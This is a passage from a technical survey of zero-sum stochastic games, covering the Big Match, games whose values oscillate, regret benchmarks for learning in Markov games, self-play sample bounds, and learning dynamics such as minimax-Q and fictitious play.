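except that it can't fall below L. The row player thus becomes more patient after good payments and less patient after bad ones. If s rises from 100 to 200, for instance, λ falls from 0.00047 to 0.00018.

The proof first compares payments with the values of the states. The counter never ends below its starting point, so its changes add up to at least zero. Therefore, apart from the stages at which s equals L, the average payment is at least the average value of the states visited, minus ε/2.

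It remains to show that the row player doesn't drift into worse states. Since the row player's strategy is optimal for the current λ,

E[λr + (1 − λ)v_λ(l)] ≥ v_λ(k),

where k is the current state. Rearranging shows that the value of the state falls on average by at most λ times the expected excess of r over v_λ(l). So the row player's position can worsen only if payments exceed what the next state is worth, and in that case the counter rises. The function −1/ln s has slope λ(s), so it rises by about λ times the same excess. The two changes cancel in the sum

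v_λ(k) − 1/ln s,

which therefore increases on average by about λε/2, thanks to the extra ε/2 in the counter. Changing λ also changes v_λ, but the series of Bewley and Kohlberg shows that this effect is small enough. The sum can't exceed 1, so the discount rates used during the game have a bounded expected total. Since λ is largest when s equals L, the expected number of such stages is bounded too, and they hardly affect the average of a long game.

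In the Big Match, v_λ at the start is 1/2 for every λ, so the counter rises by about half a point when the column player shows tails and falls by about the same amount when they show heads, much like m in Blackwell and Ferguson's rule.

Earlier strategies of this kind needed a number of memory states proportional to the length n of the game. Hansen and colleagues reduce this to a multiple of ln n by letting the counter take only the values L, cL, c²L and so on, with c slightly above 1. The counter moves rarely but in large jumps, so its average change is the one given above. For ε = 0.1, a game ten times as long needs only about 830 more memory states.

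Their strategy works even if the opponent can read the counter. But in the Big Match, the row player can't guarantee more than 0 using a finite memory that the opponent can read. With a clock and a finite private memory, the row player can get close to 1/2. Nobody knows whether these are enough to get close to the value in every stochastic game.

### Games whose values never settle

Guillaume Vigeral showed in 2013 that the limit may fail to exist if players have infinitely many actions. Renault describes a simpler example, slightly modified from one by Bruno Ziliotto. It has two ordinary states, with payoffs of 0 and 1 per stage. In the state with payoff 0, the row player chooses a number α. Play moves to the other state with probability α, and with probability α² the row player gets 0 forever. In the state with payoff 1, the column player chooses β. Play moves back with probability β, and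 with probability β² the row player gets 1 forever.

For small λ, both players want to choose about √λ. A smaller number means waiting too long in a bad state, and a larger one makes a permanent loss too likely. The column player can choose any number up to 1/2, but the row player can choose only 0 or one of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. When √λ is one of the row player's options, the value is close to 1/2. When √λ is twice one of them, the row player's best choice is off by a factor of two, and the value is close to 4/9. As λ approaches 0, the value keeps oscillating between about 1/2 and about 4/9.

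Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that their argument fails with infinitely many actions because the value of their matrix can then switch forever between different expressions in λ. In a finite game, the value is always one of finitely many ratios of polynomials in λ, which rules this out.

Ziliotto also constructed a finite game without a limit value in which the players see each other's actions and a public signal, but not the state. This refuted Mertens's conjecture that every finite repeated game has a limit value, whatever its players observe. Renault and Ziliotto later showed that the discounted value can oscillate over almost the whole range of payments. For any ε > 0, they found a game with payments between 0 and 1, six states, two actions per player and six signals, whose discounted value keeps returning to at most about ε and at least about 1 − ε.

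Infinitely many states can cause the same problem even when the players take turns and see everything. *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs* (Attia, Lichev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players move a token down an infinite tree. Each vertex has a payoff of 0 or 1, set by a coin toss before play starts, and both players know all the payoffs. The first player never has a choice. The second can choose between two branches on levels 16 to 255, has no choice on levels 256 to 65,535, has a choice again until about level 4.3 billion, and so on.

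Each range is so much longer than everything before it that it determines the average. At the end of a range without choices, the average is close to 1/2. At the end of a range with choices, it is at most about 3/8, because the second player can find a 0 on three quarters of their own moves. Attia and colleagues also prove that with random payoffs the values do converge on a large class of graphs without cycles. These graphs must look sufficiently alike from different places, and the number of reachable vertices must grow more slowly than exponentially.

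### Using a discounted strategy for the long run

Suppose a player learns the row player's optimal strategy in the Big Match for γ = 0.99, then uses it with a different discount factor. A strategy that is optimal for discount rate μ earns λ/(λ + μ) at a true rate of λ if the column player always shows tails, and μ/(λ + μ) if the column player always shows heads, so it guarantees the smaller of the two.

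| True discount factor | Value of the game | Guarantee of the strategy for γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| None (long-run average) | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner could estimate the value perfectly and still have a strategy that guarantees only 0 in the long run. Training with a discount factor closer to 1 just delays the failure. As the discount factor approaches 1, the strategy approaches always showing tails, which also guarantees 0.

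In some other games, strategies that are optimal under discounting also do well without it. Vrieze shows in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* that when both players use stationary strategies, the long-run average payoff equals the long-run average of the discounted payoffs from the states they visit. A stationary strategy that is optimal under discounting therefore guarantees a long-run average payoff of at least the lowest discounted value of any state. In the Big Match, that lowest value is 0. But if the long-run value is the same from every starting state, the strategy is nearly optimal for small λ. This holds in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to every state whatever stationary strategies the players use.

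Testing a strategy against opponents who don't adapt can hide the problem. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (Grand-Clément and Vieille, 2025) studies such opponents because in some planning problems an adversary chooses the transition probabilities once and for all. In the Big Match, the row player can toss a fair coin at the first stage and always show tails afterwards. If the column player shows heads with a fixed probability y, the row player's expected payoff per stage is y if the coin lands heads and 1 − y if it lands tails, which averages to 1/2 for every y. But a column player who shows tails once and heads from then on reduces the same strategy's long-run average to 0.

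Even against stationary opponents, small changes to the game can make simple strategies fail. Suppose the column player may also pass, which pays the row player 1/2 and never makes the result permanent. A column player who passes half the time and otherwise shows heads limits the coin-toss strategy to 7/16. Grand-Clément and Vieille show that the row player can restore the guarantee of nearly 1/2 for small λ by tossing a coin at every stage until it lands tails, and showing tails from then on. If passing instead ends the game with 1/2 forever, the value is still 1/2, but a row player who ignores the column player's actions can't guarantee more than 1/3.

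## What regret can mean in a stochastic game

A player who knows a stochastic game can compute a strategy that guarantees its value, but one who doesn't must learn while playing. In a matrix game, a learner who keeps regret small earns almost the value. In a stochastic game, it can be impossible to keep regret small against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, but a learner can still match the value.

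Most research on regret in stochastic games divides play into K episodes of H steps each. The game has S states, the learner is the row player with A actions, and the opponent is the column player with B actions. We assume that every payment lies between 0 and 1. Applying the Shapley operator H times without discounting gives the value v\* of an episode, and both players have optimal Markov strategies.

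### Where the matrix-game argument fails

The proof that average play approaches equilibrium in a matrix game requires payoffs to be linear in each player's strategy. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) note in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* that payoffs in a stochastic game are generally not linear. An action affects later states, so the expected total payoff contains products of probabilities from different steps. Averaging strategies state by state can then give a worse strategy than any of the originals, as it did with the two one-player plans in the section on Shapley's theorem.

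Learning separately in each state causes another problem. Suppose the row player can either stop and receive 0.6, or move on to a game of matching pennies that gives the row player 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Matching pennies is worth 0.5, so the row player should stop. But if both players start out showing heads 80 percent of the time, moving on yields 0.68 on average. A learner in the first state will therefore learn to move on, and must unlearn this once the column player improves.

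Both problems disappear if we treat each complete strategy as one action. The row player picks a deterministic Markov strategy at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. The payoff is linear in the probabilities of choosing each strategy, so Hedge's regret bound applies again. To play their average strategy, each player picks a past episode at random and uses their whole strategy from that episode.

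The difficulty is that there are so many strategies. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Hedge's bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so about 350,000 episodes would be enough to reduce the regret to 0.1 per episode. But after every episode the learner would have to update about 10³⁰ probabilities, and to do that it would need to know what each strategy would have earned.

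### The best fixed strategy in hindsight

Let V(x, y) be the expected total payment in an episode when the players use strategies x and y. The direct counterpart of regret in a matrix game is

max over x of Σₖ [V(x, yₖ) − V(xₖ, yₖ)],

where xₖ and yₖ are the strategies used in episode k. This benchmark rewards exploiting weak opponents. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give the example of an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Always playing paper would have won half the games, while the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average.

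Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner who sees the states and their own payments but not the opponent's actions. They prove that, for some games and opponents, the regret of any algorithm is at least of order

min{√(2ᴴK), K}.

The regret therefore grows in proportion to K until the number of episodes is of order 2ᴴ.

Their construction works like a combination lock with H secret bits. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, and in every episode the opponent secretly chooses at random which one is good. From the good state, one action leads to the next good state and the other to the next bad state. The right action depends only on the secret bit for that step and the label of the current state. A learner who enters a bad state can't return to a good one, and only a learner who ends in the good state receives the high reward.

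Because the labels are random, the learner cannot tell from the states whether it has made a mistake. Each episode tests one combination. With 20 steps there are 1,048,576 combinations, so after 10,000 episodes the learner has less than a 1 percent chance of having found the right one. A fixed Markov strategy that uses the right combination would have succeeded every time.

A learner who could see the opponent's actions would open this lock quickly. The opponent has four actions, one for each way of mapping the learner's two actions to next states. After the learner makes a mistake, the opponent must use actions that lead to the same next state whatever the learner does, and seeing those actions would reveal the mistake.

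Liu, Wang and Jin prove that seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help in general. In their construction, the learner and the opponent take turns, and the opponent's action is the next state, so seeing it adds no information. An opponent who remembers the whole episode can imitate any decision problem in which the true state is hidden, and some of these problems take exponentially many episodes to learn. Regret of order min{K, 2ᴴ} can therefore be unavoidable even if the opponent uses the same strategy in every episode and the game has a fixed number of states and actions. If the opponent instead picks at random from H Markov strategies in each episode, the lower bound is min{K, 2ᴴ}/H.

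Learning becomes feasible, at least in the number of episodes needed, if the opponent reveals their whole strategy after each episode. The learner can then estimate what every Markov strategy would have earned and run Hedge over all of them. Liu, Wang and Jin show that the regret over K episodes is of order √K, even against opponents who use the history of the episode.

The benchmark must still exclude strategies that depend on the history, unless the opponent uses few different strategies. Suppose a game has one state, both players have two actions, and the learner's only payoff is 1 for matching the opponent's action at the last step. If the opponent draws a random sequence of 20 actions for each episode, every learner wins about half of 10,000 episodes. In hindsight, the opponent's first 19 actions almost always identify the episode, so a strategy that used them to predict the last action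 would have won about 9,950 times.

These lower bounds are statistical, so they hold even with unlimited computing power. Other results concern computing time. Liu, Wang and Jin consider a learner who knows the game and faces an opponent picking at random from a small known set of Markov strategies. After each episode, the learner finds out which one the opponent used. The best Markov strategy against such a mixture can encode the solution of a logic problem. A polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order K^(1−c), for some c > 0, would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

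Bai and colleagues base a similar result on learning parity with noise. The task in this problem is to find a hidden set of positions from examples. Each example consists of random bits and a label for whether the number of ones in the hidden positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers use the problem because they believe it has no polynomial-time solution.

| What the learner observes, besides states and payments | Opponent | Result | Type | Assumption |
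|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | New random Markov strategy each episode | Regret of at least min{√(2ᴴK), K} | Statistical | None |
| Opponent's actions | One strategy with memory | Regret of at least min{K, 2ᴴ} | Statistical | None |
| Opponent's actions | H Markov strategies, picked at random | Regret of at least min{K, 2ᴴ}/H | Statistical | None |
| Opponent's actions | Markov strategies that change between episodes | No polynomial-time no-regret algorithm | Computational | Learning parity with noise is hard |
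| Opponent's strategy after each episode; game known | Small known set of Markov strategies | No polynomial-time no-regret algorithm | Computational | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms |

Hindsight regret also treats the opponent's strategies as fixed, although an adaptive opponent would have reacted differently to a different learner. Policy regret accounts for these reactions. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that keeping policy regret low is statistically hard in general, but achieves policy regret of order √T under restrictions on how the opponent responds.

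### Shapley's value as the benchmark

The other benchmark is the value of the game. Regret against the value is

Σₖ [v\* − V(xₖ, yₖ)].

Regret against the value v\* is never larger than hindsight regret, because an optimal strategy is itself a fixed strategy and earns at least v\* in every episode. It can be negative if the opponent plays badly. *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) explains that the learner needs to defend well but doesn't have to exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

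The combination lock then causes no regret. The opponent can always send the learner to a bad state, so the value is the low payment, and every learner earns at least that. More generally, a learner can secure the value by playing well in each state's matrix game, whose entries don't depend on the opponent's plans.

In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) prove a bound of this kind for a single long game of T steps with average payoffs. Their algorithm, UCSG, works in phases and assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions.

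1. Count how often each state and pair of actions has led to each next state, and list all transition probabilities that are consistent with these counts.
2. Choose the game from this list that is most favourable to the learner, and compute a nearly optimal stationary strategy for it.
3. Play this strategy until the number of observations for some state and pair of actions has doubled, then start a new phase.

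If the chosen game is accurate, the learner earns nearly that game's value, which is at least roughly the true value. If it is inaccurate in a way that lowers the learner's payoff, the learner must be visiting states where the estimates are wrong, and so collects the data to correct them.

Suppose that under every pair of stationary strategies, play reaches any state from any other within D steps on average. The main term of the regret is then of order DS√(AT), where A now counts pairs of actions. If we assume only that, whatever the opponent does, the learner has some way to reach each state, the bound grows like T^(2/3). After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. According to *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021), the slower rate arises because UCSG's analysis approximates the endless game by a series of finite ones.

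A single long game requires some such assumption. If one early mistake can trap the learner in a bad state forever, a learner who doesn't yet know this may lose a fixed amount at every later step. Splitting play into episodes avoids this problem because each episode starts afresh.

Over K episodes, Tian and colleagues achieve regret of order √K when the learner sees the opponent's actions. When the actions are hidden, their bound is of order K^(2/3) and doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. The learner then can't work out the transition probabilities, even with unlimited data, because they depend on the hidden actions.

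Whether √K regret was possible with hidden actions remained open until November 2026. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why one earlier method, which runs a separate learner in each state, achieves only K^(2/3). Suppose a second-step state gives the learner zero loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 per episode for the last 10,000. A running average of the loss never rises above 0.01, so over those last 10,000 episodes the first-step learner receives estimates that total about 50, when the true loss is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce this delay but make the estimates noisier. With a memory of W episodes, the delay adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about K/√W. The best choice is W = K^(2/3), which makes both terms K^(2/3).

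The new algorithm keeps many tables, each with a guess of every state's value. It gives more weight to tables whose guesses are consistent from one step to the next, and learns a separate strategy for each table. In each state it mixes these strategies to limit the mismatch between the estimates and the total cost of an episode. Its regret is of order H^(3/2) S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the total number of states across all steps. This is the best possible growth in K and A.

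There can be as many as (HK + 1)ˢ tables, or about 10⁴⁰ for ten states and 10,000 steps in total. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm with the same guarantee.

These algorithms let a player who starts without knowing the game earn almost v\* per episode against any opponent, with an average shortfall that tends to zero as the number of episodes grows. The theorem therefore protects a single learner, but only up to the value. Against an opponent from whom more could be won, the learner may still earn only the value for exponentially many episodes.

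In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark between the value and the best strategy in hindsight. This benchmark, the empirical value, is the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only strategies they used there at some point. If the opponent never changes strategy, regret against this benchmark equals hindsight regret. The more varied the opponent's play, the closer the benchmark can come to Shapley's value. Their polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order √(LK) if the opponent changes strategy L times, and never more than order K^(2/3). The November algorithm has regret of order √K against this stronger benchmark too.

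### When both players learn

If both players had low hindsight regret, they would find an equilibrium, by the same argument as in matrix games. But Bai and colleagues point out that this is impractical, because no polynomial-time algorithm has low hindsight regret against every opponent if learning parity with noise is hard. In self-play, where one designer chooses both players' algorithms, each algorithm only has to do well against the other.

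The solution is to run a no-regret learner in each state at each step, and to update the estimated values slowly. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) analyses a version in which the players have full information and update every state in every round. In round i, the learners in a state play a matrix game Aᵢ, whose entries are the payment now plus the current estimate for the next state. If they use the strategies xᵢ and yᵢ, the estimated value of the state changes to

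V ← (1 − αᵢ)V + αᵢ Aᵢ(xᵢ, yᵢ), with αᵢ = (H + 1)/(H + i).

After t rounds, the estimate is a weighted average of the payoffs so far, in which round i has weight wₜ(i). Let ρₜ be the largest regret of any learner in any state, computed with these weights, and let eₕ(t) be the largest error in the estimated values at step h.

The matrix Aᵢ differs from the matrix A\* with the true values by at most eₕ₊₁(i). If ȳ is the weighted average of the column player's strategies in the state, then

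V ≥ maxₓ Σᵢ wₜ(i) Aᵢ(x, yᵢ) − ρₜ

≥ maxₓ A\*(x, ȳ) − Σᵢ wₜ(i) eₕ₊₁(i) − ρₜ.

The first term of the last line is at least the true value of the state, because no strategy ȳ can hold the row player below the value of A\*. The same argument for the column player gives an upper bound, so

eₕ(t) ≤ ρₜ + Σᵢ wₜ(i) eₕ₊₁(i).

The error at one step is therefore at most the weighted regret plus an average of past errors at the next step. Now average this inequality over all T rounds. The weights that round i receives in all later estimates add up to 1 + 1/H, so the average error at step h is at most the average of ρₜ plus (1 + 1/H) times the average error at step h + 1. There is no error after the last step. Working backwards, the average error at the first step is at most

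H[(1 + 1/H)ᴴ − 1] < 1.72H

times the average of ρₜ.

This also explains the choice of αᵢ. With an ordinary average, the influence of an early round on later estimates would add up to about ln T, and this factor could compound over the H steps. Replacing the estimate completely in every round would avoid that but put all the weight on the latest round, and a no-regret learner can do badly in any single round. The weights above are a compromise between the two. With ten steps, about 91 percent of the weight eventually falls on the most recent fifth of the rounds. In a simulated game with only two steps, *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* found that complete replacement converged much more slowly.

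At the end, the players average their strategies in each state, using the same weights. Such averaging can fail in general, but here each average is nearly optimal in that state's matrix game with the true values. By Shapley's argument, such strategies are nearly optimal in the whole game. The paper proves that the equilibrium gap is at most of order H² ln T times the average weighted regret, plus a term that is usually smaller.

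Optimistic updates speed this up, as they do in matrix games. Yang and Ma (2022), in *O(T⁻¹) Convergence of Optimistic-Follow-the-Regularized-Leader in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that the gap shrinks like 1/T. The corresponding proof for matrix games uses the fact that the two players' regrets can't add up to less than zero. The sum can be negative in a stochastic game because the matrices change, but Yang and Ma show that it can't fall far enough below zero to invalidate the argument.

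### How many episodes self-play needs

Players who learn from experience see only the states they visit and the payments they receive. V-learning, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts the method to this setting and doesn't require either player to see the other's actions. Each player keeps an estimated value and a bandit learner for each state and step, and updates them only after visiting that state at that step. To encourage exploration, the estimates start at the highest possible value and include a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits.

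The final strategy is more complicated than an average. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, describe how a player uses it.

1. Pick a past episode at random.
2. In the current state, look at the visits to that state at the same step before the chosen episode, and pick one of them with the probabilities given by the weights.
3. Play as in that visit, and let its episode be the chosen one for the next step.

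This way, the player follows the same chain of past strategies that produced the value estimate. The result isn't a Markov strategy, because the random choices at different steps are linked. Jin and colleagues also give a variant that produces Markov strategies, but it requires the players to exchange some information at the end of training.

The following bounds, which omit constants and logarithms, give the number of episodes needed for an equilibrium gap of order ε. Nash Q-learning, also from Bai and colleagues, estimates a value for every pair of actions instead of every state. The model-based method estimates the transition probabilities. The last column gives the bounds as multiples of S/ε² for H = 10 and A = B = 20.

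| Method | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning (2020) | H⁵SAB/ε² | 40 million |
| V-learning (2020) | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² | 40 million |
| V-learning (2021) | H⁵S max(A, B)/ε² | 2 million |
| Best model-based method | H³SAB/ε² | 400,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | H³S(A + B)/ε² | 40,000 |

V-learning's bound has the best possible dependence on the number of actions, but its dependence on the length of the episode is worse than that of the model-based bound. If both players have the same number of actions, V-learning's bound is better only when that number exceeds H². Its advantage grows with the number of players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations of actions, but V-learning's bound for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium depends only on the largest number of actions any one player has.

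*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) closes the gap to the lower bound for players who have a simulator and can try any action in any state, so exploration is not a problem.

For players without a simulator, *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a method that needs about H⁴SAB/ε² samples. If each step counts as one sample, this is H³SAB/ε² episodes, the same as for the best model-based method. It produces a single Markov strategy for each player and stores only about SABH numbers. But the bound applies only after SABH¹⁰ samples, so for ten-step episodes it covers only ε below about 0.001. It is still an open question whether a method of this kind could replace AB with A + B and keep its other advantages.

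## Learning dynamics that reach Shapley's equilibrium

Shapley's discounted game has no last stage, so players can't work backwards from the end as they can in a game of fixed length. Most learning rules proven to converge in it update strategies quickly and value estimates slowly, so that the players face a nearly fixed matrix game in each state.

### Fast strategies and slow values

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study the mechanism in its simplest form. Both players know the game and see each other's current mixed strategies. They share a guess v(k) of each state k's value, which turns each state into the matrix game A(k, v) from Shapley's proof. Time runs continuously from t = 1. Two processes run simultaneously in every state.

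- Each player's strategy x moves towards a best response b in A(k, v), at the rate dx/dt = b − x.
- The guess moves towards c(k), the expected payoff of current play in A(k, v), at the rate dv(k)/dt = (c(k) − v(k))/t.

The guess is therefore a running average of past payoffs, and it becomes more sluggish as time passes, while the strategies do not.

If the guess stood still, the equilibrium gap in each state would shrink at the rate dg/dt = −g, by the same calculation as for fictitious play in polymatrix games. Play would then close 63 percent of its remaining gap in every unit of time. In fact the guess does move, but its speed is at most a constant divided by t, so the gap still tends to zero. Once the gap is small, c(k) is close to the value of A(k, v), which is (Tv)(k), where T is the Shapley operator. The second rule then becomes approximately

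dv/dt = (Tv − v)/t.

Tv is at most γ times as far from the true values v\* as v is, so the guess converges to v\*. The strategies converge to the optimal strategies of the games A(k, v\*), which are optimal in the whole game.

In the pennies game with γ = 1/2, treating play as already settled gives the following path.

| Time | Guess | Error | Equilibrium probability of heads at this guess |
|---|---|---|---|
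| 1 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.491 | 0.071 | 0.445 |
| 100 | 0.553 | 0.009 | 0.439 |
| 1,000 | 0.560 | 0.001 | 0.439 |

At time 10, the guess rises by only 0.006 per unit of time, so the strategies adjust fast enough to follow the changes in the matrix game.

The error of the guess can fall more slowly than 1/t, although Leslie and colleagues state that it falls at least that fast. In a game with one state, no choices and zero payments, the true value is 0 and the second rule becomes dv/dt = −(1 − γ)v/t, so the guess shrinks only like t^(−(1−γ)). With γ = 0.9, t must grow by a factor of 1,024 to halve the error. Convergence is certain but can be extremely slow when players are patient. A step size that shrinks more slowly than 1/t would help.

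Play can still get close to equilibrium when the estimate of the future payoff moves at a fixed fraction α of the strategies' speed. Baudin and Laraki (2021) prove in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games* that play ends up within Aα of equilibrium, where the constant A depends only on the payments and the discount factor. Their discrete-time version halves α whenever play has had enough time to settle, and so converges exactly. In an earlier model by Steven Perkins, players instead recalculated the future payoff from their current strategies at every moment, and Perkins could prove convergence only for sufficiently impatient players.

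### Minimax-Q

Minimax-Q, which Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced in 1994, doesn't wait for play to settle but solves the current matrix game after every move. The learner keeps an estimate Q(k, i, j) of what each pair of actions is worth in each state. After a payment r and a move to state l, the learner updates

Q(k, i, j) ← (1 − α)Q(k, i, j) + α(r + γv(l)),

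and then uses a linear program to find the value and an optimal strategy of the matrix game Q(k, ·, ·). The value becomes the new v(k).

Minimax-Q requires the learner to see the opponent's actions and to know that the game is zero-sum, but the opponent doesn't have to follow any particular rule. Csaba Szepesvári and Littman later proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the players keep trying every pair of actions in every state and the step size α shrinks suitably. Their result doesn't guarantee a rate of convergence.

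Littman tested the method on a simplified game of soccer. Two players move on a grid of 20 squares, and a player who moves into the opponent loses the ball. The discount factor is 0.9. Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions and looks for a single best action in each state. He trained two copies of each for a million steps, one against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. He then froze each strategy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each strategy won.

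| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, self-play | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written player | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Trained challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |

The self-play Q-learner had the best results against the first two opponents but never scored against its challenger. Ordinary Q-learning finds deterministic strategies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. An optimal strategy would have won half of its games against any challenger, so minimax-Q had not fully converged.

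### Fictitious play

Players can avoid solving a linear program at every step by responding to what they have seen. In the version of fictitious play by Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, each player records how the opponent has acted in each state and plays a best response to that record. When play visits state k and the opponent chooses action j, the row player updates a belief ŷ(k) about the opponent's strategy and an estimate Q of what each pair of actions is worth:

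ŷ(k) ← ŷ(k) + α(j − ŷ(k)),

Q(k, i, j) ← Q(k, i, j) + β(r(k, i, j) + γ Σₗ q(l | k, i, j) v(l) − Q(k, i, j)).

In the first line, j stands for the strategy that always plays action j. In the second, v(l) is the payoff the player's best response would earn in state l according to the current belief and estimates. Both step sizes decrease as the number of visits to the state grows, and β decreases faster, so β/α tends to zero.

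Players don't need to know that the game is zero-sum, but the proof is harder when they don't. Each player calculates v(l) from their own beliefs, so the two players' estimates need not add up to zero. The matrix games they think they are playing may then not be zero-sum, and fictitious play can fail to converge in games that aren't.

Let D be the largest absolute value of the sum of the two players' estimates, over all states and pairs of actions. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar show that while the estimates barely change, fictitious play brings the sum of the two best-response payoffs in each state down to at most λD, for any λ slightly above 1. Because the payments cancel, the slow update then moves the sum of the estimates towards a target of at most γλD in absolute value. If we choose λ below 1/γ, this target is smaller than D, so D shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1, for example,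 the target is at most 0.88D. Once the matrix games are nearly zero-sum, the argument continues as in the previous subsections.

The beliefs about both players converge to a stationary equilibrium if play visits every state infinitely often. These beliefs are averages of past actions, so average play converges, but the actions themselves may keep switching. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* extends the convergence result to star-shaped networks.

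Players who don't know the payments or transition probabilities can estimate Q from experience instead. They then have to choose a random action with some probability ε, and the limit is only an approximate equilibrium. If payments lie between −1 and 1, the paper bounds what a player could gain by deviating by

4ε(1 + γ)²/(γ(1 − γ)⁴).

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar simulated a random game with three states, four actions per player, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. The bound for this game is about 200, although no player could gain more than 10. The value estimates still approached the equilibrium values in the simulation, but more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the game. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the method than the bound is, but it covers only one small game.

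### Learning without seeing the opponent

In many settings a player sees only the state and their own payments. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, give a rule for such players, who may not even know that they have an opponent. Each player estimates what their own actions are worth against whatever the opponent is currently doing. After playing action i in state k, receiving r and moving to state l, the player updates

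q(k, i) ← q(k, i) + (α/x(i))(r + γv(l) − q(k, i)),

v(k) ← v(k) + β(Σᵢ x(i) q(k, i) − v(k)),

where x(i) was the probability of choosing i. Dividing by x(i) compensates for actions that the player rarely tries. If α is 0.01 and the player chooses an action 10 percent of the time, its estimate moves by a tenth of the error when the player uses it, which is 0.01 of the error per visit on average. (The rule caps the step at 1.) The next strategy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q(k, i)/τ), where τ is a temperature, as in a quantal response equilibrium.

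The opponent's strategy affects q directly, so a player can respond to that strategy without observing it. Again, β must fall faster than α. If τ falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the true values, and a weighted average of each player's strategies converges to an equilibrium strategy. If τ stops at a positive level, the estimates and averages end up close to these limits. Neither result gives a convergence rate or applies to the players' current strategies.

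The simulations used five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, with 20 runs. The value estimates approached the equilibrium values, but the test was easier than this setup suggests, because payments grew so quickly with the state's number that those in the fifth state were typically thousands of times larger than those in the fourth. In the version meant to converge exactly, the temperature started at 0.07, and according to the paper's formula a player would have to visit a state about 10⁹⁸ times to halve it. The simulation therefore tested play at an almost constant temperature and did not test the limit in the theorem, which no player will get near.

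### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of a stationary strategy to increase the player's total payoff. They need no separate value estimate, but the payoff is not concave in the player's own strategy. In the pennies game, if both players adjust at equal speed, their strategies cycle around the equilibrium, as in ordinary matching pennies. With finite step sizes, strategies near the equilibrium drift away from it.

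Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich proved in 2020 that if one player learns much faster than the other, the slower player's strategies are nearly optimal on average over the run. The faster player is nearly always playing a best response, so the slower player is in effect increasing what their own strategy guarantees. In the pennies game, if the column player learns faster, the row player gets close to the optimal 44 percent heads, while the column player keeps switching between heads and tails. Both players can learn from their own payments alone.

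Sayin, Zhang and colleagues object that different step sizes amount to coordination, since the players must agree on who will learn more slowly. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) reports a convergence rate of k^(−1/3) after k steps for one policy gradient method in zero-sum stochastic games. It also proves a faster rate of 1/k for other two-speed processes, but the proof doesn't immediately cover these games because their payoffs are neither convex nor concave.

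### Rates for the strategies in use

A player who acts on their current strategy needs a guarantee that the last iterate converges. Optimistic updates with added randomness provide this guarantee when both players know the game and see what each action would earn. Shicong Cen, Yuejie Chi, Simon Du and Lin Xiao proved in 2023 that an optimistic form of Hedge with an entropy bonus, combined with slower value updates, converges at a geometric rate to a quantal response equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* adapts this approach to networks. In matrix games, gradually reducing the entropy bonus leads the current strategies to a Nash equilibrium, but Cai, Luo and colleagues note that the known rate is only about T^(−1/4).

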